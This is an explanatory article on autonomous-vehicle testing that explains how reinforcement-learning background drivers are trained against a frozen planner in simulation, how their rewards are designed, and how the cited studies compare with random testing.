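# Evolving scenario generation for autonomous-vehicle testing: training adversarial drivers against the system under test

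## How a background driver is trained to test an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a car driven by software that locates the car and the objects around it, plans a path and a speed, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Developers need to find out where this software fails before it carries passengers, and again each time they change it. They do much of this testing in computer simulations of roads and traffic, where a crash hurts nobody. The software they are testing is called the system under test (SUT). Here it is usually only the decision-making and planning part, which takes in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and outputs decisions to brake, follow or change lane. The car that the SUT controls is the vehicle under test, and every other car in the simulated traffic is a background vehicle. Each background vehicle needs a driver model, which is a rule or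 a learned policy that selects its next move.

In many simulation tests, the background driver follows a fixed script. Researchers can also train a background driver by trial and error against the vehicle under test, rewarding the driver when that vehicle gets into trouble. A background driver trained or chosen to cause such trouble is called an adversary.

### Rare failures and scripted traffic

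The obvious way to measure a car's safety is to drive it on public roads and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, worked out how long that would take. Traffic in the United States in 2013 produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the probability of completing one mile without a fatal crash, and *C* the confidence a tester wants. The number of failure-free miles the tester needs is then

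$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

For the death rate of human drivers and 95% confidence, *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the calculation assumes no deaths during those miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

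Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since come close to the smaller distance. Its listed mileage for five American cities adds up to about 271 million miles through June 2026, and it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. So road driving can support strong statistical claims, at least about injuries. But the required distance changes with the death rate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest official estimate, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, and at that rate the formula gives roughly 294 million miles. Road mileage also comes too late for a developer who wants to know what a new version of a planner gets wrong before the public encounters it.

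Replaying recorded traffic in a simulator is of limited use because recordings contain mostly ordinary driving. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, point out that dangerous events are therefore as rare in direct replay as in the recordings. Testers can instead script dangerous events by hand. In a predefined scenario, they fix the background vehicles' movements before the test starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, give the example of a car that begins a lane change at second 2 and takes three seconds to complete it. Testers can vary the starting gap or the speed and run thousands of versions, but within each version the car follows its script regardless of what the vehicle under test does. In an evolving scenario, the background vehicles have driver models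 that react and make decisions throughout the test, so what happens depends on how the vehicles interact. Wang, Ma and Lai (2024), in *A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation*, make a similar distinction between non-adaptive and adaptive scenarios.

In this example of a cut-in, the vehicle under test is travelling at 25 metres per second, and a background car in the next lane is 30 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second. The vehicle under test is cautious and starts to slow down at once. The table compares a script that uses Wu and colleagues' timing with a background driver that responds to the vehicle under test. The speeds and distances are invented for illustration.

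| Time | Vehicle under test | Scripted background car | Responsive background car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s, starts braking | 20 m/s, 30 m ahead | 20 m/s, 30 m ahead |
| 1 s | 22.5 m/s | 20 m/s, 26 m ahead | 26 m ahead, starts to slow |
| 2 s | 20 m/s, stops braking | 25 m ahead, starts its lane change | 18 m/s, 24 m ahead, stays in its lane |
| 3 s | 20 m/s | 25 m ahead, a third of the way across | 16 m/s, 21 m ahead, starts its lane change |
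| 5 s | 20 m/s if it has not reacted | 25 m ahead, lane change complete, equal speeds | 13 m ahead, two thirds of the way across, 4 m/s slower |

The early braking has made the scripted test harmless. Against the responsive driver, the same braking only postpones the problem, and the SUT now has to brake again or change lane. If the SUT had instead accelerated as hard as it braked here, it would have come alongside the scripted car a little after second 3, partway through the lane change, and the scripted car would have steered into its side. An engineer would learn little about the planner from that crash.

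Scripts still have some advantages over evolving tests. An engineer can run exactly the same test on two versions of the software. Ding and colleagues note that fixed trajectories are easier to control than policies, though less flexible. Evolving tests also take more effort to design and more computing to run, and Wang and colleagues note that the behaviour of learned drivers can be hard to interpret.

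To decide whether a run was dangerous, a tester needs a measure. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For a car following another in the same lane,

$$TTC = \frac{X_L - X_F - l_L}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where *X* is position, *v* is speed, *l* is length, and the subscripts *L* and *F* stand for the leading and following cars. The top of the fraction is the gap between them. At second 5 in the table, the responsive car is 13 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 4 metres per second, so once it occupies the lane the TTC is about 13 / 4 = 3.25 seconds. The scripted car is moving at the same speed as the vehicle under test, the gap is not closing, and the formula gives no value at all.

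TTC can miss the danger in that last case. A car that follows two metres behind another at equal speed has no finite TTC, although most people would call this dangerous. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, found that testers usually track either the smallest TTC or the smallest distance during a run, and count the run as critical if the value falls below a threshold they choose. A safety-critical scenario is thus a test segment that ends in a crash or in a near-crash by some stated threshold. Studies with different thresholds can report very different numbers of safety-critical scenarios from similar driving.

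### Reinforcement learning with the SUT in the loop

Background drivers can react to other cars without being hostile. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula, sets a car's acceleration from the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, and it produces sensible drivers that seldom cause a crash. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human driving, produces more lifelike drivers, but a faithful copy of human drivers will also seldom cause a crash. Reinforcement learning lets the tester choose the driver's goal. Wu and colleagues see lower fidelity, meaning a weaker match between simulated and recorded human driving, as the drawback, because without data to guide training, the driver may not learn to drive as people do.

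In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a sequence of decisions by trying them and scoring the results. The state is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars. An action is what the program does next, such as pressing the brake or starting a lane change. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. After each action the program receives a reward, a number the tester defined in advance.

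A good move may bring its reward only later. The responsive car in the table began to slow at second 1, and the difficulty for the vehicle under test appeared several seconds afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to the return. A driver trained with γ close to 0 favors immediate rewards, while one trained with γ near 1 has reason to set up a difficult situation for the vehicle under test in advance.

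Many of these systems use two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs an action. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. After each step, the training program compares the critic's earlier estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. It then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. Wu and colleagues use a version called Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), which keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. After training, only the actor is needed to drive.

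The mathematical frame for all this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which give the chance of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, with no need for earlier history. When the learner is an adversary, the SUT belongs to the environment, and its decisions go into the transition probabilities:

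$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u \mu(u \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

Here μ is the SUT's policy, *u* is the action it takes, and *T* is the simulator's model of how cars move. The goal is to find the adversary's policy π that maximizes expected discounted return under these probabilities.

Under this equation, the adversary does not need the SUT's code, because it trains only on what the vehicle does on the road. Replacing the SUT changes μ and therefore the training problem, so an adversary that works well against one planner may do poorly against another. For this reason, Wu and colleagues connect the actual SUT to the training simulation. The equation also assumes that the SUT's action depends only on the state *s*. A planner with memory, such as one that tracks how long a neighbour has been drifting towards the lane line, breaks this assumption unless the state includes some recent history.

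Wu and colleagues call their arrangement SUT-in-the-loop training. The details vary between systems, but with a single adversary and an actor-critic algorithm, the loop runs roughly as follows.

1. The engineers connect the SUT to the simulator and freeze it, so that it drives but does not learn.
2. The simulator places the vehicles on the road and outputs the starting state.
3. The adversary's actor takes in the state and outputs an action, usually with some random variation so that it tries new things. The SUT takes in its own view of the traffic and outputs an action for the vehicle under test.
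4. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and outputs the new state.
5. The reward function scores the result.
6. The training program stores the old state, the adversary's action, the reward and the new state.
7. It draws a batch of such stored steps, old and new, and uses them to update the critic and then the actor.
8. Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the vehicles crash or time runs out. The simulator then sets up a new run, and training goes on until the adversary's return stops improving.

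After training, the engineers test the car by freezing the adversary as well, letting it drive in new simulated traffic, and keeping the segments that meet their definition of safety-critical. Because the adversary is trained to make danger common, the share of runs that end in a crash is not an estimate of how often the car would crash on a real road. Estimating the real crash rate from the simulated one is a separate statistical problem.

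Much of the difficulty is in step 5. Wu and colleagues warn that putting too much weight on hostility produces background cars that drive into the vehicle under test from all directions. The reward is the algorithm's only means of distinguishing an informative crash from a worthless one.

### An adversary with three choices

In a small invented example, an adversarial driver can cut in front of the vehicle under test with a gap of 8, 15 or 30 metres, and at first it chooses each gap a third of the time. The tester gives the driver a reward of 1 for a near-crash, 0.2 for hard braking that leaves a safe margin, and 0 otherwise.

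Suppose the SUT responds badly only to a gap of about 15 metres. At 8 metres, its emergency routine triggers immediately and the car brakes hard but safely. At 30 metres, little happens. At 15 metres, the planner treats the adversary's car as an ordinary car to follow, brakes late and comes within a second of hitting it. In each round, the adversary tries all three gaps. The training program then multiplies each gap's probability by *e* raised to the power of that gap's reward, and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

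| | 8 m gap | 15 m gap | 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After round 1 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| After round 2 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| After round 3 | 8% | 88% | 4% |

The adversary has moved to the middle gap because this particular SUT does badly there. A tester writing scripts by hand might well have concentrated on the 8-metre gap, which looks the most dangerous. The principle is the same for real adversaries, but they make many decisions per run from a continuous range and try one action at a time, so their learning is slower and much noisier than in this example.

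If the engineers fix the late braking, the frozen adversary will still choose the 15-metre gap 88% of the time, and most of its runs will pass without incident. Those runs test the 15-metre gap well but provide little evidence about anything the repair may have broken elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues similarly note that a search method may suit one product better than another, so the number of failures it finds is not enough to rank them.

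The example also gives a way to ask how human the adversary is. Suppose recordings show that people who cut in leave gaps of 8, 15 and 30 metres in 2%, 18% and 80% of cases. These shares are a very simple naturalistic distribution, the probabilities with which human drivers take each action in a given situation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, *p*, lies from another, *q*:

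$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In words: for each action, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under *p* than under *q*, and average those logarithms using the probabilities in *p*. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the adversary after round 3, measured against the human drivers, it is

0.08 ln(0.08/0.02) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.18) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.80) ≈ 1.39.

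The divergence depends on the order of comparison. Measured the other way, from the human drivers to the adversary, it is about 2.08, because the adversary almost never keeps the 30-metre gap that people use most. Testers can use the divergence to report how far a trained driver has moved from human habits. They can also subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, so that the adversary departs from those habits only where the gain exceeds the penalty. Even if the divergence is small at each step, a run may not be believable, because the deviations add up over many decisions.

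### What "evolving" can mean

The word "evolving" covers three different arrangements in this field, and they support different conclusions about the car.

In the narrowest sense of evolving scenario generation, drivers respond to one another within a run, but no driver model improves from one run to the next. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a diffusion model controls one adversarial car. A diffusion model is a generative network that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. The designers trained the network beforehand and steer its output towards hostile behaviour as it generates each trajectory. Ordinary background cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and pedestrians and other non-vehicles replay recorded movements. The tested planner reacts to the adversary during the run, so danger arises from their interaction, without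 a scripted collision or any training against that planner.

In SUT-in-the-loop training, the adversary also changes between runs while the SUT stays frozen. The numbered steps above and the three-gap example both use this arrangement. It suits testing because every failure comes from one fixed version of the software, which the engineers can then examine.

The driving policy can also learn alongside the adversary. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a framework that trains the driving policy on generated adversarial scenarios and adjusts which scenarios it selects with the help of a program that predicts the policy's current ability. If the adversary and the driving policy both learn, each trying to defeat the other, training becomes a min-max game. The purpose is then to improve the car rather than test it. A failure from early in training may come from a version of the policy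 that has since been replaced, so the finished policy needs a separate test with learning switched off.

Testers also use evolutionary algorithms, a separate method from training a background driver. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of scenario settings, such as starting speeds and distances, then mutates and recombines the most dangerous ones. Each scenario it produces may be entirely scripted.

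### How much feedback the adversary gets

Methods also differ in how much they use the SUT's behaviour to build a test. Some don't use it at all. Zhong and colleagues describe one such method that reconstructs crashes from police reports, and another that makes the cars nearest to the vehicle under test rush at it for three seconds. These tests need few resources, and the tester can prepare them without access to the SUT. But their difficulty depends on how well the designer guessed what would be hard for the SUT, and a situation that human drivers can't handle may be easy for software.

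The platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) gets more information by recording a run first. It uses the recording to select a hostile but physically possible path for a nearby car, then applies that path in a second run. Two runs take very little computation compared with the many that reinforcement learning needs. However, because the nearby car drives differently in the second run, the SUT may too, and a path chosen to fit its old response can miss the new one. In the cut-in table, a path selected from a run in which the SUT kept its speed would be badly timed if the SUT braked instead. More elaborate methods in this middle group run a batch of simulations, study the results and generate another batch, so they can correct such misses between runs but not during one.

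An adversary that gets a response at every step can correct itself within the run. Its policy takes in the new state several times a second, including what the vehicle under test has just done. Zhong and colleagues classified 32 testing methods in 2021 and found 5 with no feedback, 24 that learned between simulations and only 3 that updated at every step, all using deep reinforcement learning. They also rated the step-by-step methods as needing the most access to the running simulation.

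A system can have feedback within a run, learning across runs, or both. The adversary in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* drives alongside a planner that reacts to its moves, but its encounters with one planner do not change how it drives against the next. A driver trained with the SUT in the loop has both, because it responds at each moment in ways it learned from many earlier encounters with the same SUT. This makes it good at finding that planner's particular mistakes, but it also means the driver may need to be retrained when the planner changes.

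## One adversarial car rewarded for causing a crash

The simplest reward for an adversary is 1 when the vehicle under test crashes and 0 otherwise. Early systems used similar rewards, and their adversaries often drove straight into the vehicle or repeated a single maneuver. Later designs change the reward to discourage these behaviors.

### Early systems

Adaptive stress testing, a method for finding a system's most likely failure, began in aviation, where engineers used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. Their adversary controls the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors. Its reward is

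$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the adversary's action is under a statistical model of pedestrians and sensors. The large penalty makes any collision score higher than no collision, and the collision that needs the least unusual behaviour earns the highest return.

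The system under test was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that responded only to pedestrians already in the road. In one of three set-ups, a pedestrian walking more or less steadily stepped off the kerb too late for the car to stop. The clear fix was to make the car watch for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two, Koren and colleagues blamed pedestrians who had moved into the car's path, and concluded that these collisions gave a designer nothing to fix.

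Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same problem with cars. The system under test was a rule-based driver on a two-lane, one-way road, and it failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. An adversary rewarded only for causing that failure did so in 98.0% of 1,000 runs, but it also failed in 98.0% of them itself, because it was deliberately colliding with the other car. Wachi then also gave the adversary a personal reward for keeping to the centre of the road and arriving quickly.

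That change alone cut the tested car's failure rate to 5.4%, close to the 3.4% it had with a harmless car beside it. The adversary now drove well but rarely saw a failure to learn from, and it received any reward for one only at the end of the run. Wachi therefore spread this reward over the moments when the adversary was close to the tested car, and drew training examples separately from failed and successful runs. Wachi also re-ran failures with fewer background cars to find which ones had contributed. With all three changes, the tested car failed in 78.1% of runs and the adversary in 2.8%. In one run, the adversary caused the tested car to hit a rock without touching anything itself.

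In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) instead limited what the adversary could do. They put it in front of the vehicle under test and let it control only its own acceleration, so it could not hit that vehicle from behind as an earlier adversary had done. Its reward at each step was 1/*h*, capped at 100, where *h* is the time headway (the gap between the cars divided by the following car's speed). The reward was 0.5 at the intended headway of 2 seconds and 10 at 0.1 seconds.

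Two neural-network drivers were tested, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in ten hours of hand-designed tests. The imitation driver looked safer in those tests because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the other driver's fell to 1.11. Across 50,000 adversarial runs each, the imitation driver crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning driver 16 times. The imitation driver kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the car ahead was braking. All 16 of the reinforcement-learning driver's crashes came in tests that let the adversary exceed 30 metres per second, the top speed in that driver's training.

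### A hundred adversaries in a lane-change test

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tries to collect many different attacks on one planner. The vehicle under test has 300 metres and 30 seconds to move into the lane on its left. One background car drives ahead of it in its own lane, and it must merge between two more in the target lane. A single policy controls the throttle and brakes of all three background cars, and none of them can steer. They are therefore one adversary for the learning algorithm, which avoids the harder problem of getting separate drivers to cooperate.

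The adversary's reward is

$$r_{adv} = -r_{SUT} + \beta\, r_{rule}$$

The first term is the negative of the score for the vehicle under test. That score is 100 for a completed lane change, −50 for a collision, and 0.1 times the vehicle's speed at all other steps. The second term, *r_rule*, is weighted by β and equals −50 if a background car breaks a traffic law and 0 otherwise. The adversary can thus gain 50 from a crash in which no background car breaks the law, and it loses 100 if the lane change succeeds.

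Chen and colleagues tested two lane-change planners. One was rule-based and changed lanes only when the gap was large enough. The other used reinforcement learning to decide when to start a lane change, while conventional software handled the path and steering. Both completed more than 99% of lane changes in ordinary simulated traffic.

The researchers trained an ensemble of 100 adversaries against each planner, starting each adversary with different random network weights. They also left out the random variation in actions that normally helps a learner explore. Without it, training tends to stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy might do better. Most users of reinforcement learning try to avoid local optima, but the researchers wanted them because each might exploit a different weakness in the planner.

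Some of the 100 were bound to resemble one another, so Chen and colleagues grouped them afterwards. Comparing the networks' weights directly was not feasible. Instead, they ran each adversary many times and estimated how often its runs passed through each state, meaning each combination of positions and speeds. They compared two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

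$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure gives the same result in either order, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence from which it is built. The DP-means clustering algorithm then assigned each adversary to the nearest group, or started a new group if the nearest was further away than a threshold. DP-means does not need the exact number of groups in advance, but Chen and colleagues set the threshold from an approximate number they wanted, so the final number depended partly on that choice.

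The learned planner completed 99.2% of its lane changes in ordinary traffic but crashed in 90.6% of runs against the adversaries. Sometimes it hit one of the cars ahead, and sometimes it stopped although it had room to move over. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included only ordinary traffic. The rule-based planner completed 7.1% of its lane changes but avoided a crash in most runs. In most of the attacks on it, the two cars ahead blocked the way while the car behind closed the gap. The 7.1% figure is poor evidence of a defect, because a careful human driver would also stay in lane if there were no gap.

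### Why a crash-only reward leads to ramming

The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, regardless of who hit whom. Discounting also makes earlier crashes worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 20 steps from now is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and a crash 100 steps from now only 0.37. Suppose that ramming works 98% of the time within 20 steps, and that luring the vehicle under test into a real mistake takes 100 steps and works 60% of the time. Ramming then has an expected return of about 0.80 and luring about 0.22, so an adversary that learns well will ram.

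Chen and colleagues' rule term reduces the reward for an unlawful crash. If the penalty applies once, at the moment of the crash, that reward is 50 − 50β. With β = 1, the setting they used, an unlawful crash earns 0 and a lawful one earns 50. With β = 0.1, an unlawful crash earns 45, almost as much as a lawful one, and is often easier to cause. When they trained adversaries with β = 0.1, the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the vehicle under test. Both planners crashed less often as β rose, so a crash rate from such a test is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty. Even with β = 1, an adversary that is about to lose 100 because the lane change is succeeding still does better by ramming.

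A penalty for breaking traffic rules also depends only on the adversary's behavior. A background car can obey every traffic law and still cause a crash in which the vehicle under test made no mistake.

### Why training settles on one attack

Koren and colleagues' reward gives every collision the same final score of 0. A repeated collision therefore scores as well as the first, and a different collision scores worse if it needs slightly more unusual behaviour. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested this reward in a crosswalk scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked for 25 failures. All 25 were of one type, which the leading car could not have prevented. It had stopped well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moved too close to it.

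They then added a term that gave a larger reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. The same number of search steps again produced 25 failures. This time 15 were of the old type, 4 came from the leading car braking too little for a pedestrian, and 6 came from the second car following the first too closely.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the adversary produces its own training data. As one attack starts to work, the adversary uses it more and learns less about the alternatives. Kuutti and colleagues saw each training run converge on a single behaviour, which differed between runs. In one run, the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, and then braked. In another, it slowed both cars down, accelerated away, and braked as the follower tried to catch up. Repeating the training can therefore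 find a new attack, but only by chance. Chen and colleagues' ensemble also depends on chance, since none of its 100 adversaries has any information about what the others have found.

### Training adversaries in series

In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) train 100 adversaries one after another, rewarding each for attacks unlike those already stored and for crashes in which the vehicle under test responded badly. Corso and colleagues had tried these two remedies separately and left combining them to future work.

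To judge the response, both groups use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules associated with the company Mobileye. If every driver followed the rules, no collisions would occur. The longitudinal rule sets the minimum safe distance between two vehicles travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}} \right]_+$$

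The rear car travels at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The response time is ρ, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b_min* is the minimum braking it must then apply, and *b_max* is the front car's maximum braking. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The formula assumes a bad case in which the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as it can.

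For example, suppose the vehicle under test is driving at 20 metres per second behind a car doing 15. With *a* = 2, *b_min* = 4 and *b_max* = 8 metres per second squared, and the 0.1-second response time that Cai and colleagues use, the minimum distance is 2 + 0.01 + 51.0 − 14.1, or about 39 metres. With a response time of 1 second it would be about 67 metres, so the verdict on a car can depend heavily on parameters that the tester sets.

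A gap below the minimum does not by itself put the vehicle under test at fault, because another driver may have caused it by cutting in. If the gap in the example shrinks to 25 metres, the vehicle under test has 0.1 seconds to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. If it does, its response is proper even if a crash follows. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. Corso and colleagues treat a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short, since a short longitudinal gap alone does not endanger two cars side by side in separate lanes.

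Cai and colleagues say they reward moments when the tested vehicle responded improperly. Their printed formula is looser and counts every moment when either distance is below its minimum. An adversary could raise that count just by driving close.

To compare attacks, Cai and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which measures the difference between two sequences that may have different lengths. Each attack is a sequence of points that hold the adversary's position and speed. The algorithm matches the points of one sequence to those of the other in order, and may match one point to several. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between point *i* of the first sequence and point *j* of the second, the lowest total cost of matching up to those points is

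$$C(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{C(i-1,j-1),\; C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1)\}$$

When only speeds are compared, the total difference between an adversary that drives at 10, 10 and then 5 metres per second and one that drives at 10 and then 5 is 0, because both 10s in the first sequence match the single 10 in the second. Against a car that drives at 5 and then 10, the total is 10. The method treats a longer version of the same manoeuvre as the same attack. This avoids storing near-copies, but it can hide a difference in timing that matters to a planner.

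The complete reward, with the weights renamed here, is

$$R = \begin{cases} w_1\bar{D} + w_2P & \text{if the vehicles crash} \\ -w_3 - w_4d + w_2P & \text{if the run ends without a crash} \\ -w_5|v| - w_6|a_{adv}| & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

with a further deduction for breaking traffic rules. *D̄* is the average time-warping distance from the new attack to the stored ones, and *P* is the share of moments that the RSS test flags. The final distance between the two vehicles is *d*, *v* is the speed of the vehicle under test, and *a_adv* is the adversary's acceleration. The last line rewards the adversary for slowing the other vehicle down and for driving smoothly. In the baseline version, any crash earned a fixed 100. Here a crash that repeats a stored attack earns very little from the first term.

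After training each adversary, the program adds its attacks to a store and sorts them by how much they differ from the rest. The store holds up to 15 attacks, and when it is full the program drops the least distinctive. The next adversary trains against the updated store.

Cai and colleagues ran the method in the CARLA driving simulator on an unprotected left turn across an oncoming car and on a crossing with a pedestrian. One system under test was BehaviorAgent, CARLA's built-in driver, which receives exact information about nearby traffic. The other was Interfuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. They compared the method with the baseline reward and two other attack methods, one that alters existing trajectories and one that optimises the adversary's starting position.

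The average share of moments flagged by RSS nearly doubled, from 1.79% under the baseline reward to 3.55%, but the training rewarded exactly this quantity. The share of crashes that exposed a fault in the tested car is more useful to a developer. For the comparison methods, this share was only about half in the left turn and nearly 90% at the crossing, where a slow pedestrian has little chance of running into a fast car. Cai and colleagues report that their method improved the share by up to 16.33% on average.

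To measure variety, Cai and colleagues compared the 15 most dissimilar attacks from each method. The average time-warping distance between attacks was 29% to 356% higher for the series. The adversaries had trained on this measure, but the series also did better on a separate one, how widely positions and speeds were spread over a grid, with one exception for speed. When they tested the parts of the method separately, the RSS term contributed most to the number of crashes that exposed a fault, and the store contributed most to variety. Adding the reward for variety slightly reduced the number of crashes that exposed a fault.

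In one left-turn crash, the oncoming car entered the junction and began to swerve away while Interfuser continued at full throttle. Interfuser braked only when the other car was already on its planned path. By then Interfuser was travelling at 8.72 metres per second and could not stop in time. Cai and colleagues concluded that Interfuser does not anticipate other vehicles' movements. BehaviorAgent had a similar weakness, reacting only once a car occupied the next points on its route.

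RSS checks whether the vehicle under test followed certain rules once the situation became dangerous, not whether it could have avoided the crash. The method also needs new training for each type of scenario, and Cai and colleagues expect it to train poorly with several background cars.

### Does learning beat random testing?

Chen and colleagues compared their adversaries with ordinary traffic, and Cai and colleagues compared theirs with other purpose-built attacks. A tester would also want to know how many failures occur when the background traffic acts at random, a baseline that needs no training.

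In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated a 2023 study by Haq, Shin and Briand to check its finding that MORLOT, a test generator based on reinforcement learning, clearly beat random generation. MORLOT controls the weather, a pedestrian and a car in front of the vehicle under test. It is meant to make TransFuser, the neural network driving that vehicle, violate six requirements, such as keeping its lane and not hitting the car in front.

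A setting in the original code determined how the simulator detected collisions. By default, random runs counted a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero, but in many actual collisions it stayed slightly above zero. MORLOT's runs also used the simulator's collision sensors. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three routes, for four hours each time, and tried random generation with both kinds of detection. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

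| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensors, MORLOT and random generation showed no statistically significant difference in how many of the six requirements they broke. Learning had appeared to have an advantage because of how the code counted collisions.

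Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT had learned so little. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return for each action in each state. But each state consisted of 19 precise numbers, so almost every state was new and had no useful entry in the table. MORLOT also worked on whichever unbroken requirement had the highest current reward. After breaking the easy ones, it spent the rest of its time trying, without success, to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs.

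They then reduced the task to one requirement, not hitting the car in front. Q-learning still did no better than random generation. A deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network and can treat similar states alike, found about twice as many collisions as random generation on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route.

The reward explains much of that loss. At each step the adversary received 1 divided by its distance from the vehicle under test, and it received a million for a collision. On the left-turn route, it learned to stay close without colliding. The random car drove mostly straight because its small steering changes cancelled out. It hit an obstacle ahead and stopped partly in the lane of the vehicle under test, which then ran into it. Most of the deep Q-network's successes on the other two routes also came from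 the front car crashing into something at the roadside and leaving its tail in the lane. Training produced more examples of the same weakness that random driving exposed.

For roughly the first 50 minutes of each four-hour run, the deep Q-network was still exploring and did no better than random, so a tester with only an hour of simulation would have gained little from it.

Later work reports larger gains. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, tested a generator called AVASTRA on four roads and found it up to 275% better than random search. AVASTRA changes the weather and adds vehicles and pedestrians, so the result does not isolate the value of training one hostile driver. The choice of reward still matters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous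 Vehicles*, tested Interfuser on six roads, comparing two ways of pursuing several kinds of failure at once. Training with a separate reward for each kind of failure tended to produce more violations and a wider range of scenarios, while adding the rewards together with equal weights tended to produce more severe violations.

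## Background drivers modelled on human social behaviour

A designer who rewards an adversary for crashes has to keep it from ramming, and it may still end up repeating one attack. Some researchers instead give the background drivers no hostile goal. They train these drivers to travel quickly, smoothly and safely, but vary how much each driver's reward depends on how other cars fare. Two such drivers heading for the same gap are in conflict even though neither gains from a crash, and the vehicle under test has to cope with many ordinary conflicts like this.

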